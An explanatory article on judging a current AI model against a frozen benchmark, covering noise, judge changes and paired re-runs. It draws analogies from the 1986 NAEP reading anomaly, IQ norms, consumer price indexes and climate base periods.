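# Judging a Current AI System Against an Earlier, Frozen Benchmark

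## What a comparison with a frozen benchmark claims

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A frozen benchmark keeps its questions, scoring rule and recorded scores as they were on an earlier date, so that people can compare a newer system with an older result. The older result is the baseline, and the model that produced it is the reference system. Developers use frozen benchmarks to compare new models with their predecessors, and outside researchers use them to look for drift, meaning a change over time in a system's behaviour or in the test that measures it. The practice is much older than AI. School authorities repeat old exam questions to follow standards across decades, and statistical offices express prices relative to a base year.

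Suppose that in 2024 a tester sent a chatbot 100 requests for help with something harmful, and the model refused 80 of them. Today the tester sends the same 100 requests to the model's successor, which refuses 92. The natural reading is that the system's behaviour changed and the successor is more cautious. But the test may have changed instead. Somebody has to decide whether a half-answer wrapped in warnings counts as a refusal, and a new judge (the person or model that scores answers which a program cannot check automatically) may be more generous than the old one. The conditions of testing may have changed too, for instance if the tester now puts a different standing instruction in front of each request. And chance may have moved the score, since a language model chooses its words partly at random and can refuse a request once and answer it the next time. Put as a sum:

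*observed difference = change in system + change in test + change in conditions + noise*

The last three terms are large enough to matter. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) ran 876 harmful prompts 20 times each on four small open models, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures (temperature controls how randomly a model chooses words). A judge model labelled every response as refusal, partial help or compliance. Although the models never changed, 18 to 28% of prompts, depending on the model, received more than one label. At temperature 0, where a model always takes its most probable next word, 5 to 12% still received more than one label, partly because of rounding in the hardware and partly because the judge was inconsistent. Conditions also mattered. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the share of prompts whose label varied between seeds rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6%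 at temperature 1.

Of Larsen's results, the effect of changing the judge is the most relevant to the example. Llama 3.1 8B had a refusal rate of 83.1% with one judge model and 79.3% with another, using the same prompts and rubric. Changing only the judge therefore moved the rate by nearly 4 points, about a third of the 12-point gap. These numbers should be applied to the example with some caution. Flips on single prompts partly cancel out in a total, so an overall refusal rate is steadier than the flip rates suggest, and Larsen tested only models of 7 to 12 billion parameters.

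Freezing the questions therefore removes only part of the second term. The two terms can also interact. If a new judge misclassifies the successor's polite deflections as refusals but classifies the older model's blunter responses correctly, the error depends on both the test and the system, and the same correction won't work for both scores.

### What can be frozen

A tester can hold six things fixed, each independently of the others:

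- The questions, word for word. This makes both models face the same requests, though it cannot stop published questions from finding their way into a later model's training data.
- The answer key or, for refusals, the written rule for what counts as one.
- The judge. For a judge model this means a model snapshot, a dated version whose weights the provider says will not change. For human judges it means the same people, or at least people with the same training.
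- The harness, which is the software, prompts, tools and limits through which a model takes the test. Temperature and the number of attempts belong here.
- The recorded scores, preferably question by question and with the full text of the answers.
- The reference system, in a form that somebody can still run.

The test term depends on the questions, the answer key and the judge, while the conditions term depends mostly on the harness. Changes in conditions can have a large effect on scores. In 1986, for example, scores on an American school reading test appeared to collapse after its organisers put familiar questions in different booklets.

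Recorded scores keep anyone from quietly revising the baseline. The reference system, a working copy of the old model, lets a tester measure the unwanted terms instead of assuming that they are zero. This copy is also the item most likely to be lost. Providers decide how long old commercial models stay available, and in 2023 OpenAI kept old snapshots available for only a few months, as the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor noted in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023).

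### Four claims, in rising order of demand

People draw at least four conclusions from a pair of scores like 80 and 92, and each requires more evidence than the one before.

The weakest is that something changed. It requires only that noise be an unlikely explanation. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, divides the noise into two parts: prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to one question, and data noise, which comes from having drawn these questions and not another equally good set. The two variances add up to the total. For 80 and 92 out of 100, the textbook standard error of the difference (its typical size from chance alone) is

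$$\sqrt{\frac{0.80 \times 0.20}{100} + \frac{0.92 \times 0.08}{100}} \approx 0.048,$$

or 4.8 points. The gap is two and a half times that, and chance would produce one so large a little more than once in a hundred comparisons.

That looks comfortable, but textbook standard errors may be too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines understate them by 40 to 60%. If that held here, the true figure would lie between 8 and 12 points, and the gap would no longer stand out clearly from noise. One remedy in the same paper is a null test, which draws two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero, and measures how far apart the scores fall. *Measuring what matters* (Bean, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences and found that only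 16% used statistical tests in their comparisons.

Claiming that refusals rose *by 12 points* requires more support. Even with the textbook error, the 95% interval runs from about 2.5 to 21.5 points. The tester must also show that the test and conditions terms are zero, or estimate and subtract them, and must say what population the figure describes. If only these 100 requests matter, prediction noise is the only noise, as Wang points out. If they represent harmful requests in general, data noise counts too, and rerunning the same 100 will never reduce it.

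A claim that the present level is acceptable needs a threshold and a reason for it, which no benchmark contains. Eight answers out of 100 might be tolerable if they concern song lyrics and intolerable if they concern nerve agents. An improvement on 80 is reassuring only if somebody had good reason to accept 80, or to set the limit somewhere below 92. It also matters what the score measures. Bean and colleagues found that roughly half of the benchmarks they reviewed test abstract notions such as "harmlessness" without a clear and uncontested definition.

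The most demanding claim is causal, for example that the developer's new safety training produced the rise. A successor usually differs from its predecessor in many ways, so even a clean before-and-after difference cannot show which change caused it. Testing one cause requires a comparison in which only that cause varies, and even then the mechanism may not be the obvious one. In Larsen's experiment, the models complied least often, 3.0% of the time, at the highest temperature. Larsen suggests that the output at that setting may have been too incoherent to engage with the request, so the low rate does not necessarily mean that randomness makes models safer.

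### Capability and behaviour

A benchmark score records behaviour, which is what a model does in response to a given prompt in a given setting. Readers often want to know about capability, which is what the model can do when prompted well. Narayanan and Kapoor trace the two to different stages of training. In their account, capabilities come from pre-training, a long and expensive first stage that developers do not repeat for an existing model. Fine-tuning, which costs far less and happens regularly, then shapes how the model responds and can bring out or suppress a capability. One would therefore expect a deployed model's behaviour to change while its capabilities stay much the same, and they interpret GPT-4's changed scores on a set of prime-number questions in 2023 this way. Their account applies to updates of a single model, since a successor with its own pre-training can differ in both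 behaviour and capability.

The distinction between capability and behaviour affects what we can conclude from a change in score. If a model answers a capability question correctly without having guessed or memorised the answer, it has the capability. A wrong answer may only mean that the prompt failed to bring the capability out, so a falling score is weak evidence of lost ability until someone has tried other prompts. The successor's 92 refusals on the refusal test describe its response to 100 particular wordings. They don't show whether it could supply the same harmful information to a user who asked in another way. That is a serious gap in a safety case built on refusals, but behaviour is the right thing to measure for a customer who wants to know how the product handles plain requests. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a change in a model's responses can also break software built on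 it, even if the model could still do the same things under a new prompt.

### Quoting an old score or re-running the old system

The tester in the example can compare the 80 recorded in 2024 with today's 92, which is a historical comparison, or run the 2024 model again today with the same judge and harness as its successor, which is a side-by-side comparison. Suppose the old model now scores 84. Because the model is the same, the 4-point difference from its recorded score must come from the test, the conditions or noise. The estimated change from the old model to the new one therefore falls from 12 points to 8.

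Running both models on the same questions also reduces the noise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this a "free" reduction. Questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, so taking the difference question by question cancels much of the variation in difficulty. Wang calculates the gain for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, using models that solve about half of them. If a tester compares only the overall averages, two models must differ by 11 points for the gap to be significant at the usual 5% level. Pairing the results by question lowers that to 8 points, and also averaging several answers per question lowers it to between 2 and 4.

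If the old model is no longer available, saved records can provide part of what a re-run would. Question-level results still allow pairing. If they showed that 14 requests had moved from answer to refusal and 2 the other way, the standard error in the refusal example would drop from 4.8 points to 3.8. Saved answers are more useful, because rescoring them with today's judge can reveal any change in judging. Re-runs also have limits. A harness built around the new model may handicap the old one, and if the questions have leaked since 2024, only the new model can have trained on them.

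Medicine has debated the same choice for half a century. Past patients who stand in for a comparison group in a new trial are called historical controls, and in 1976 the statistician Stuart Pocock proposed six conditions for using them, reprinted in *Summarising salient information on historical controls* (Hatswell, Freemantle and colleagues, 2020). The past patients must have had the same precisely defined treatment as the new control group, in a recent study with the same entry requirements and methods of evaluation. Their important characteristics must be comparable, the same organisation must have run both studies with largely the same investigators, and there must be no other reason to expect different results. Pocock meant these as conditions for adding past patients to a randomised control group, not for replacing one. Results could differ even between closely matched studies. *Assessing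 Clinical Trials* (Gore, 1981) reports Pocock's check of 19 pairs of consecutive trials that had a treatment in common. Survival on that treatment differed at the 2% significance level in four pairs, when fewer than one would be expected by chance. Gore also notes that non-randomised studies suggested anticoagulant drugs prevented 53% of deaths after a heart attack, while randomised trials later put the figure at 20%.

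In a non-inferiority trial, researchers compare a new drug with an established one and use no placebo, so they must take the established drug's benefit from older trials. *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), guidance from the American drug regulator, the FDA, calls the belief that this benefit still holds the constancy assumption. It asks that the new trial resemble the older ones in patients, doses, accompanying treatments and definitions of outcome. The assumption can fail even if the drug itself hasn't changed. ACE inhibitors were shown to help in heart failure before beta blockers and spironolactone became standard, and nobody knows whether the old benefit persists on top of those drugs. The guidance also distinguishes showing that a new drug has some effect from showing that it keeps enough of the established drug's effect. Older trials indicated that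 streptokinase, a clot-dissolving drug, lowered deaths after a heart attack by at least 2.1 percentage points. Ruling out a loss of that size would show that a new drug, reteplase, had some effect. The stricter limit, based on clinical judgement, was that reteplase must not lose more than half the benefit, or 1.05 points.

Regulators sometimes accept historical comparisons. In *The Use of External Controls in FDA Regulatory Decision Making*, Jahanshahi, Gregg and colleagues (2021) found 45 approvals between 2000 and 2019, mostly for rare diseases, in which the FDA relied on controls from outside the trial. Testing Treatments explains in *Comparing patients given treatments today with apparently similar patients given other treatments* that such evidence is reliable when the effect is dramatic, such as when some patients begin to survive a disease that had always been fatal. By that standard,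 a rise from 5 refusals to 95 would still be convincing even if a change of judge had shifted the count by as much as Larsen measured. For a rise from 80 to 92, the tester would want to rerun the old model, or at least rejudge its saved answers, before attributing all 12 points to the new model.

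## A school reading test that appeared to show a collapse in 1986

A developer who keeps an old model can run it again beside the new one, but a testing agency cannot retest the nine-year-olds of 1984 at age nine. It can only keep the old test and give it to current pupils. The organisers of the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which has tested samples of American pupils since 1969, did this in 1988 to find out whether a sudden fall in reading scores was real.

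NAEP estimates how well whole age groups perform and does not score individual children. Its organisers reuse questions from one round to the next to compare successive groups of pupils. They published about half of the reading questions from 1970-71 and kept the rest secret for later use. Reading performance improved between 1971 and 1984, though it levelled off in the 1980s. Between 1984 and 1986, the average for 17-year-olds fell too sharply to be credible, according to *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments* (Haertel, 2016). The average for 9-year-olds fell less, and the average for 13-year-olds rose slightly.

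*Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) describes several reasons officials had to distrust the figures. The 13-year-olds' scores looked normal, and so did the results in other subjects. Test publishers and state officials had seen no similar fall in their own reading scores. Archie Lapointe, NAEP's executive director, thought a real decline of that size would have been obvious to everyone. His staff held back the report while they looked for a cause, and they considered whether the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, which happened on a testing day, had affected the scores.

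Many of the questions were the same as in 1984, but the way they were presented had changed. NAEP's contractor, the Educational Testing Service (ETS), assembled questions into blocks and blocks into booklets, and between the two rounds some questions moved to a different place in the booklet and appeared alongside different questions. The 1986 round was the largest so far, covering mathematics, science, computer competence, history and literature as well as reading, and a booklet could contain blocks from several subjects. Pupils took the test 22 days earlier in the year and had more questions to answer about their background.

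ETS first looked for an error of its own. In *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988) ruled out mistakes in sampling, scaling and quality control. They could not rule out the changes to the test or estimate their effect from the data they had. Pupils had taken different versions in 1984 and 1986, so either a weaker group or a harder test would have produced the same numbers.

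The federal Education Department appointed its own panel of 15 experts, chaired by Haertel. The panel mostly blamed the design and administration of the test, according to Rothman (1988), *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design*. Its members noticed that the gap between strong and weak readers was much wider in 1986 than in 1984, which suggested that the changes to the test had mainly hurt weaker pupils. They also suspected that the 1984 average for 17-year-olds was inflated, because school reforms in 1983 might have led more struggling students to drop out for a time. One panellist, the Harvard reading researcher Jeanne Chall, dissented, arguing that the decline was real and that the move away from phonics might have harmed weaker nine-year-old readers. Haertel replied that curricula don't change fast enough to explain so large a drop.

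### Giving both tests in the same year

New data could settle what the old data could not. During the 1988 round, NAEP gave the 1984 test to one group of pupils and the 1986 test to another, randomly equivalent group. Both groups came from the same population in the same year, so apart from chance any gap between their averages had to come from the tests. Subtracting that gap from the original fall leaves the part that belongs to the pupils:

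$$\text{change in pupils} = (S_{86} - S_{84}) - (N_{88} - O_{88})$$

Here $S_{84}$ and $S_{86}$ are the averages recorded in 1984 and 1986, $O_{88}$ is the 1988 average on the 1984 test, and $N_{88}$ is the 1988 average on the 1986 test.

To illustrate the split with invented numbers, suppose the recorded average fell from 290 in 1984 to 280 in 1986, and pupils in 1988 average 289 on the 1984 test and 282 on the 1986 test. Pupils score 7 points lower on the newer test, so 7 of the 10 lost points come from the test and 3 from the pupils. The 1988 pupils can also be compared directly with those of 1984, 289 against 290, because both groups took the same test. The 7-3 split is right only if the newer test lowered scores as much in 1986 as it did in 1988, which nobody could go back and check.

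In their published analysis, *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment*, Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990) concluded that average reading proficiency had declined slightly at all three ages between 1984 and 1986 and had returned to its 1984 level by 1988, as Rothman (1990) reported in *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*. The test therefore caused most of the sharp fall among 17-year-olds. For 13-year-olds, the correction turned a small gain into a small loss, so the altered test had apparently raised their scores. No single adjustment would have corrected all three averages. The rebound also counts against Chall's explanation, because a change in teaching methods strong enough to cause the drop would be very unlikely to reverse within two years.

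Even so, the experiment measured only the combined effect of the changes. It could not separate the effects of the question order, the earlier date and the extra background items, and the analysts called the results "not fully understood". They thought the most likely cause was that pupils saw the 1984 questions in a different context in 1986. Zwick (1992) later attributed the drop only "in part" to changes in order and context, and NAEP never reported the 1986 reading results as part of its trend.

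The report ended with a maxim that people in educational testing still repeat: "When measuring change, do not change the measure." The Center for Assessment's *Don't Go Changing* credits it to Albert Beaton, one of the ETS analysts, and cites it to argue for keeping state tests stable. In a memo on maintaining NAEP's trends, Andrew Ho explains why the maxim is hard to follow. Changing the measures weakens an agency's basis for measuring progress, but what pupils learn also changes, so measures that stay fixed gradually become worse at capturing what pupils are learning now.

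### Linking two tests through common questions

Linking places results from two different tests on one scale, so an agency can replace some questions without losing the comparison. Kolen, in *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP*, describes two ways to collect the data. An agency can assign pupils at random to the old or the new test, as NAEP did in 1988, or include a set of common questions in both tests. The common questions should cover the content of the whole test and must appear in the same context each time.

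Suppose one group of pupils took an old test, another group took a new test years later, and four questions appeared in both. Analysts first estimate how hard each question was for each group that took it. An average pupil in the group has an even chance of answering a question of difficulty 0 correctly, and harder questions have higher values. The unit is the standard deviation of the group's ability, which measures how widely its pupils are spread around their average.

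| Common question | Difficulty for the old group | Difficulty for the new group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.50 | −1.04 |
| 2 | −0.50 | −0.24 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 1.50 | 1.36 |
| Mean | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| Standard deviation | 1.118 | 0.894 |

Because each group's average serves as its own zero, the two columns use different scales. A straight line converts new values into old ones:

$$\text{old value} = A \times \text{new value} + B, \qquad A = \frac{s_{\text{old}}}{s_{\text{new}}}, \qquad B = m_{\text{old}} - A\, m_{\text{new}}$$

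where *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the common questions' difficulties. In the example, *A* is 1.118 / 0.894, or 1.25, and *B* is 0 − 1.25 × 0.16, or −0.20. The average pupil in the new group, who stands at 0 on the new scale, therefore stands at −0.20 on the old one. When ETS built its NAEP scale, it made one standard deviation equal to 50 points, as figures in Stedman (2009), in *The NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessment*, imply. On such a scale the new group would be 10 points behind. The value of *A* also shows that the new group's abilities are spread a quarter more widely.

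All of this assumes that the four questions are as hard as they ever were, so that any change in how hard they appear comes from the pupils. That assumption failed for NAEP in 1986. When a familiar question became harder because of its place in the booklet, the calculation made pupils look like weaker readers. Haertel concludes that analysts cannot treat questions as independent indicators that work the same way in any setting. The same caution applies to anyone who links two versions of an AI benchmark through shared questions.

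### When a single question drifts

A question can become easier or harder for reasons unrelated to the skill it is supposed to measure. In an example Kolen takes from Zwick, NAEP used the same science question about acid rain in 1978, 1982, 1986 and 1988, and pupils got better at it over those years. They probably improved because acid rain had been in the news, so the gain is weak evidence of a better grasp of science. A question whose content goes out of date can become harder for pupils who are no less able than earlier pupils.

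When there are few common questions, one such drift can reverse a conclusion. Suppose question 3 in the table had been in the news and its difficulty for the new group was −0.24 instead of 0.56. The mean of the new column falls to −0.04 and its standard deviation to 0.872, so *A* becomes 1.28 and *B* becomes 0.05. The new group now appears to be between 2 and 3 points ahead of the old group when it is 10 points behind. A real test has many more common questions, so each one has less effect on the result.

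To find a drifting question, analysts convert all the new difficulties to the old scale and look for one that doesn't fit. A line drawn through questions 1, 2 and 4 still gives *A* = 1.25 and *B* = −0.20. It puts question 3 at −0.50 on the old scale, but the recorded difficulty is 0.50. That gap of one standard deviation is a good reason to leave question 3 out of the link, since the other three questions agree exactly. NAEP's analysts check for drift in every round of the trend test and exclude questions whose estimated difficulty has shifted greatly or whose answers fit the statistical model badly. In 1994 they found that 3 of 195 reading questions seemed to work differently from before, so they treated them as new questions and estimated their difficulty again.

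The check can only find a question whose difficulty has changed differently from the others. If most of the common questions become easier together, because teachers coach pupils on them or the topics become familiar, the line moves with them and the analysts see an improvement in ability. Stedman notes that in the 1970s pupils scored higher on NAEP questions that the organisers had already published. Kolen reports the British statistician Harvey Goldstein's argument that, over a long enough period, some questions on almost any test will become easier and others harder, which makes it hard to separate changes in the questions from changes in the pupils. Goldstein recommended following relative differences, such as the gap between boys and girls in science, and giving less weight to absolute trends.

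Relative comparisons also depend on the test. Kolen compared the science results of two NAEP assessments from 1996, one of which had older content and more multiple-choice questions. On that assessment, the median 13-year-old boy scored 0.34 units above the median girl, where a unit is half the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. On the other, the gap among eighth-graders, who are about the same age, was 0.13 units.

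### One assessment for the trend and another for the present

NAEP has those two assessments because it wanted both stability and relevance. When ETS redesigned the programme in 1984, it kept testing smaller samples of pupils by the old methods, including the tape recordings of the questions that set the pace. After the 1986 anomaly this became a separate programme, the long-term trend assessment, which used the same booklets and procedures each time. The other programme, main NAEP, could change, and it changed substantially in mathematics in 1990 and in reading in 1992. In the new reading test, pupils spent well over half their time writing their own answers.

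The two programmes differ in more than their questions. According to the National Assessment Governing Board's *The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) Long-Term Trend Symposium* (2017), the trend assessment samples pupils aged 9, 13 and 17 and gives only national results, while main NAEP samples pupils by school grade and also reports on states and districts. They use different scales, and their trend lines do not quite match where they cover the same years. Kolen found it difficult to say how much each difference contributes to the mismatch.

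Keeping a test unchanged for decades causes problems. The trend assessment follows objectives that educators wrote for reading in 1979-80 and for mathematics in 1981-82. Its science questions were outdated by the end of the 1990s, and nobody was sure how to write comparable replacements, so the governing board suspended the subject. The writing trend ended too, because weaknesses in its design made the results unstable. In 2002, Congress passed a law that requires NAEP to continue the trend in reading and mathematics.

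Even these could not stay completely frozen. The law required suitable testing arrangements for pupils with disabilities and pupils still learning English. NAEP introduced them in 2004, when it also dropped the tape recordings, removed "I don't know" as an answer option and updated some reading passages. To protect the trend, it repeated the 1988 method, which it calls a bridge study. One sample of pupils took the assessment under the old procedures and another under the new ones, and the results differed by only a few points. When such a difference is too large to ignore, analysts can estimate it and adjust later scores so that they remain comparable with earlier ones.

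Kolen favoured further study of a trend test that replaces a few questions at a time under strict specifications, and *NAEP Framework and Trend Considerations* (2022) proposes small, continuous revisions to NAEP's content instead of an occasional large one. Either approach makes each change easier to check. Many small changes could still add up to a large one, so an occasional comparison with a much older version would remain useful.

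The trend series is still running, although budget problems interrupted it. After the 2012 round, NAEP postponed the 2016 round to 2020 and then, for a time, to 2024, but it did test pupils in 2020 and 2022. In 2025, about 15,000 nine-year-olds and 16,000 13-year-olds took part, according to K-12 Dive. The results came out in June 2026. Nine-year-olds scored 4 points higher than in 2022, though LA School Report adds that only the boys' gains were statistically significant. In reading, boys gained 7 points and girls gained 1. Among 13-year-olds, scores in both subjects were lower than in 2020, continuing a decline that began in 2012. Chalkbeat's *New NAEP scores offer optimism for younger students* (2026) notes that 13-year-olds now read only slightly better than their counterparts in the 1970s. Main NAEP cannot support that comparison because its reading trend starts in 1992. But the long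 comparison covers the kind of reading described in the older objectives, so it would miss progress in skills that schools have begun to teach since.

### IQ scores and the age of the norm

Intelligence tests raise a related problem, because an IQ score has meaning only relative to a reference group, called the norm group. The publisher gives the test to this large sample and sets the group's average at 100 and its standard deviation at 15. A score of 115 is therefore one standard deviation above the average of the norm group, which may have taken the test decades earlier.

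In the 1980s the political scientist James Flynn gathered studies in which the same people had taken an older and a newer IQ test. They tended to score higher against the older norms, because the newer norm groups had set a higher standard. In the United States the gain came to about three IQ points per decade over much of the twentieth century, and researchers have since found gains in many other countries. This rise is known as the Flynn effect. Flynn doubted that people had become that much more intelligent, and the debate over drifting test questions raises the same problem, that a change in scores may not reflect an equal change in ability.

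If average scores rise by three points per decade, a person who matches today's average would score about 106 against norms that are 20 years old. This matters near a cut-off, such as the IQ of about 70 that is customarily one of the criteria for diagnosing an intellectual disability. Someone who scores 74 against 20-year-old norms would score about 68 against current ones, and in American courts this difference can affect whether a defendant may face the death penalty. Routinely deducting three points per decade is not reliable everywhere, though, because the gains have slowed or reversed in some countries, including Norway and Denmark. Publishers update the norms from time to time by testing a new group and setting its average at 100. This makes scores current again but hides the accumulated gain unless somebody gives the old and new editions to the same people.

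## Price indexes and climate records: when a base period is kept and when it is renewed

The publisher of an IQ test renews its norm group because psychologists want to know how a child compares with other children today. Statistical offices face a similar decision about prices, and weather services about temperature. Each compares the present with a chosen stretch of past time, called the base period, and must decide whether to keep that period or move it forward.

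### Old baskets and new ones

A consumer price index measures how much the prices that households pay have risen. To calculate the simplest kind, the Laspeyres index, a statistician takes a list of what households bought in the base period and works out what the same list costs today. The Paasche index starts from what households buy today and compares its present cost with what it would have cost in the base period. The Fisher index is the geometric mean of the two, which is the square root of their product. If *p* is the price of a good, *q* the quantity that households buy, 0 the base period and *t* the present, then

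$$P_L = \frac{\sum p_t q_0}{\sum p_0 q_0}, \qquad P_P = \frac{\sum p_t q_t}{\sum p_0 q_t}, \qquad P_F = \sqrt{P_L \times P_P}$$

Suppose a household buys 10 loaves of bread and 10 cuts of beef at a dollar each, for 20 dollars in total. Beef then rises to 2 dollars while bread stays at 1, and the household switches to 16 loaves and 4 cuts. The old basket now costs 30 dollars, so the Laspeyres index is 30/20, or 1.50. The new basket costs 24 dollars and would have cost 20 at the old prices, so the Paasche index is 24/20, or 1.20. The Fisher index is the square root of 1.50 × 1.20, about 1.34.

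The same shopping therefore gives an inflation rate of 50%, 20% or 34%. The household probably cares about its cost of living, meaning how much more it must spend to be as well off as before. Spending 50% more would certainly be enough, because 30 dollars would buy its old basket again. It would probably be more than enough, because at the new prices the household would rather buy less beef. Spending 20% more would not be enough. The 24 dollars would buy 16 loaves and 4 cuts, which the household could have bought for 20 dollars at the start, when it chose 10 of each instead. As long as its tastes haven't changed, its cost of living has risen by between 20% and 50%.

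Economists call the Fisher index "superlative" because it closely approximates a cost-of-living index without detailed knowledge of people's preferences. Another superlative formula, the Törnqvist index, raises each good's price ratio to the power of its average share of spending in the two periods, then multiplies the results together. In the bread-and-beef example it gives 1.33, almost the same as the Fisher index. The Boskin Commission, a panel of economists reporting to the US Senate, recommended formulas of this kind in *Toward A More Accurate Measure Of The Cost Of Living* (1996).

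A frozen AI benchmark resembles a Laspeyres index because each kind of question keeps the weight its makers gave it at the start. If people now use chatbots mainly for programming, the average score on an old set of mostly trivia questions may be a poor measure of how the product has changed for them.

### The 1996 estimate and the dispute over quality

The commission examined the American consumer price index (CPI). The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which publishes the index, then renewed its basket only about once a decade. The commission estimated that the index overstated the rise in the cost of living by 1.1 percentage points a year, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 1.6. Substitution of the bread-and-beef kind accounted for 0.40 points, with 0.15 from households switching between categories of goods and 0.25 from switching within a category, such as between varieties of apple. Shoppers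 moving to cheaper stores added 0.10. The largest part, 0.60, came from new products and quality improvements that the index did not capture.

A bias of 1.1 points a year compounds to about 14% over a dozen years. It affected the federal budget because Congress had tied Social Security pensions and income-tax brackets to the CPI. The Congressional Budget Office calculated that it would add about $148 billion to the federal deficit in 2006.

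Economists disagreed mainly about the 0.60 points for quality. BLS could measure substitution by recalculating the index from existing data with a different formula, but there was no equivalent calculation for quality. The commission went through 27 categories of spending and used research on particular products where it existed. For products that had not been studied, it extended results from similar ones. For example, it assigned toys and sports equipment a bias of 2% a year because research on household appliances had found 3%. Critics pointed out that BLS already made large adjustments for quality. According to an article in The New York Review of Books, some economists believed these adjustments might overstate improvements by at least as much as the commission thought BLS understated them. An overstatement of 0.60 points would offset the other 0.50 points of bias and leave the total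 close to zero.

Medical care shows why the two sides could disagree so much. A price index for heart-attack treatment, built from input prices as the CPI was, rose 3.3% a year between 1983 and 1994. When researchers counted the years of life that newer treatments added, the price fell 1.1% a year. The choice between these figures depends on whether the product is a day in hospital or a longer life, and more price data would not settle that.

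One of BLS's methods for adjusting prices for quality resembles running an old and a new AI model side by side. When two versions of a product are on sale at the same time, BLS can treat the difference in their prices as the value of the difference in quality. The commission objected that if customers then switch to the more expensive new version, they must value the improvement at more than the price difference. The method would therefore attribute too little of the price change to better quality.

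The estimate of 1.1 points also applied to a particular time, so it would be a mistake to subtract it from a recent inflation figure. GAO's *Consumer Price Index*, a review by Congress's auditors, counted seven changes BLS made to its methods between December 1996 and June 1999. Gordon, in *The Boskin Commission Report*, a retrospective by a member of the commission a decade later, separates the bias in 1995-96 from any that remained after the reforms.

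A better method can also distort a record if it isn't applied to earlier years. Until the early 1980s, the CPI measured homeowners' costs through house prices and mortgage rates. BLS then switched to the rent that owners would pay for similar homes, which the commission considered an improvement, but didn't revise the earlier figures. The version of the index used to adjust Social Security payments switched in 1985. From then on, it was 4.7% higher than it would have been if BLS had used the rent method throughout. The commission cited a Treasury estimate that this inconsistency had added $271 billion, including interest, to the federal debt by 1996 through Social Security alone.

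### Chaining and the error it can build up

Baskets go out of date quickly. In a record of more than 300 million purchases of food, drink and household supplies between 2012 and 2019, products that shoppers had bought in the first month made up only 32% of spending by the last. A statistical office that renews its basket needs a way to join the old index to the new one, and the usual way is chaining. It measures the price change over each short interval with the basket for that interval, then multiplies the links together:

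$$I_{0,t} = I_{0,1} \times I_{1,2} \times \cdots \times I_{t-1,t}$$

If prices rise by 3% on the first year's basket and by 2% on the second year's, the chained index is 1.03 × 1.02, or about 1.051.

BLS renewed the spending weights in the US CPI every 10 to 15 years for the index's first 50 years, every two years from 2002, and every year from January 2023. According to BLS's *2023 CPI Weight Information*, the latest change cut the average delay between a purchase and its use in the index from 36 months to 24. Yearly weights also make sudden shifts in spending easier to see. Petrol's share of household spending fell from 3.37% in 2019 to 2.57% in 2020, a drop that the two-year average of 2.98% partly hid. When BLS recalculated the index for 2002 to 2020 with yearly weights, inflation was only 0.031 percentage points a year lower.

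BLS has also published a chained CPI since 2002. It uses the Törnqvist formula and adds a new link every month. The formula needs current spending data as well as current prices, and spending data take longer to process, so BLS first issues an estimate and replaces it with a final figure a year later. An office that wants an accurate index immediately has to use an older basket.

Chaining can introduce an error that no single link reveals. Cage, in *Chain drift in the Chained Consumer Price Index*, illustrates this with an example from the economist Gregory Kurtzon. Two goods have equal weight, and their prices swap back and forth between 1 and 2 dollars. Each month one price doubles and the other halves, so the average of the two price ratios is

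$$\frac{2 + 0.5}{2} = 1.25$$

The index therefore records 25% inflation every month. After two months both prices are back where they began, but the chained index stands at 1.25 × 1.25, or about 1.56. After a year it exceeds 14. A direct comparison of the first month with the last would show no change. This accumulated error is called chain drift.

Taking a geometric mean would remove the error in this example, because the geometric mean of 2 and 0.5 is 1. Other kinds of drift can remain. People stock up during a sale and buy less than usual for some time afterwards, so quantities are still low when the price returns to normal, and a chained superlative index can end up too low.

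To test for drift, analysts can add an artificial final period with the same prices and quantities as the first, then multiply all the links together. The product should be 1, and any difference is an error in the chain. Cage combined this test with two other checks on American data from December 1999 to December 2017. Comparison with a method that uses many periods at once suggested that drift had added about 0.11% to the price change in the chained CPI. A Laspeyres index with monthly links drifted substantially. BLS reports that it found no chain drift when the weights were renewed yearly, which suggests that the length of the links matters as well as the formula.

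### Two base periods for temperature

Temperature is simpler than prices in one respect, because a degree means the same in every year. Climate scientists usually report an anomaly, the difference between a temperature and the average for the same place over a reference period. Each station's anomalies are measured from its own average, so scientists can combine records from a mountain station and a coastal one even though their temperatures are very different.

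The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather and climate, sets the standard reference periods for climate records. It uses 30-year averages, called climatological standard normals, because shorter averages would depend too much on natural variation. The periods once did not overlap (1901-1930, 1931-1960, 1961-1990). In 2015, according to WMO, its members redefined the standard normal as the average over the most recent 30 years ending in a year that ends in 0, now 1991-2020. They kept 1961-1990 as a second reference period for assessing long-term change.

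The two periods serve different users. A normal also works as a rough forecast, and an old one forecasts badly in a warming climate. For example, someone who estimates energy demand for 2023 to 2025 from the 1961-1990 normal is likely to get the wrong answer (WMO, 2021). A farmer deciding when to plant has the same reason to prefer the newer normal. For monitoring climate change, however, WMO's *Updated 30-year reference period reflects changing climate* (2021) recommends keeping the fixed period, so that scientists in different decades and countries measure from the same point.

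Changing the base period does not change the amount of warming in a climate record. If a station's average temperature was 10.0 °C in 1961-1990 and 10.9 °C in 1991-2020, the difference is 0.9 °C whichever period is used as the base.

| Year | Temperature | Anomaly from 1961-1990 | Anomaly from 1991-2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 10.1 °C | +0.1 | −0.8 |
| 2000 | 10.7 °C | +0.7 | −0.2 |
| 2020 | 11.3 °C | +1.3 | +0.4 |

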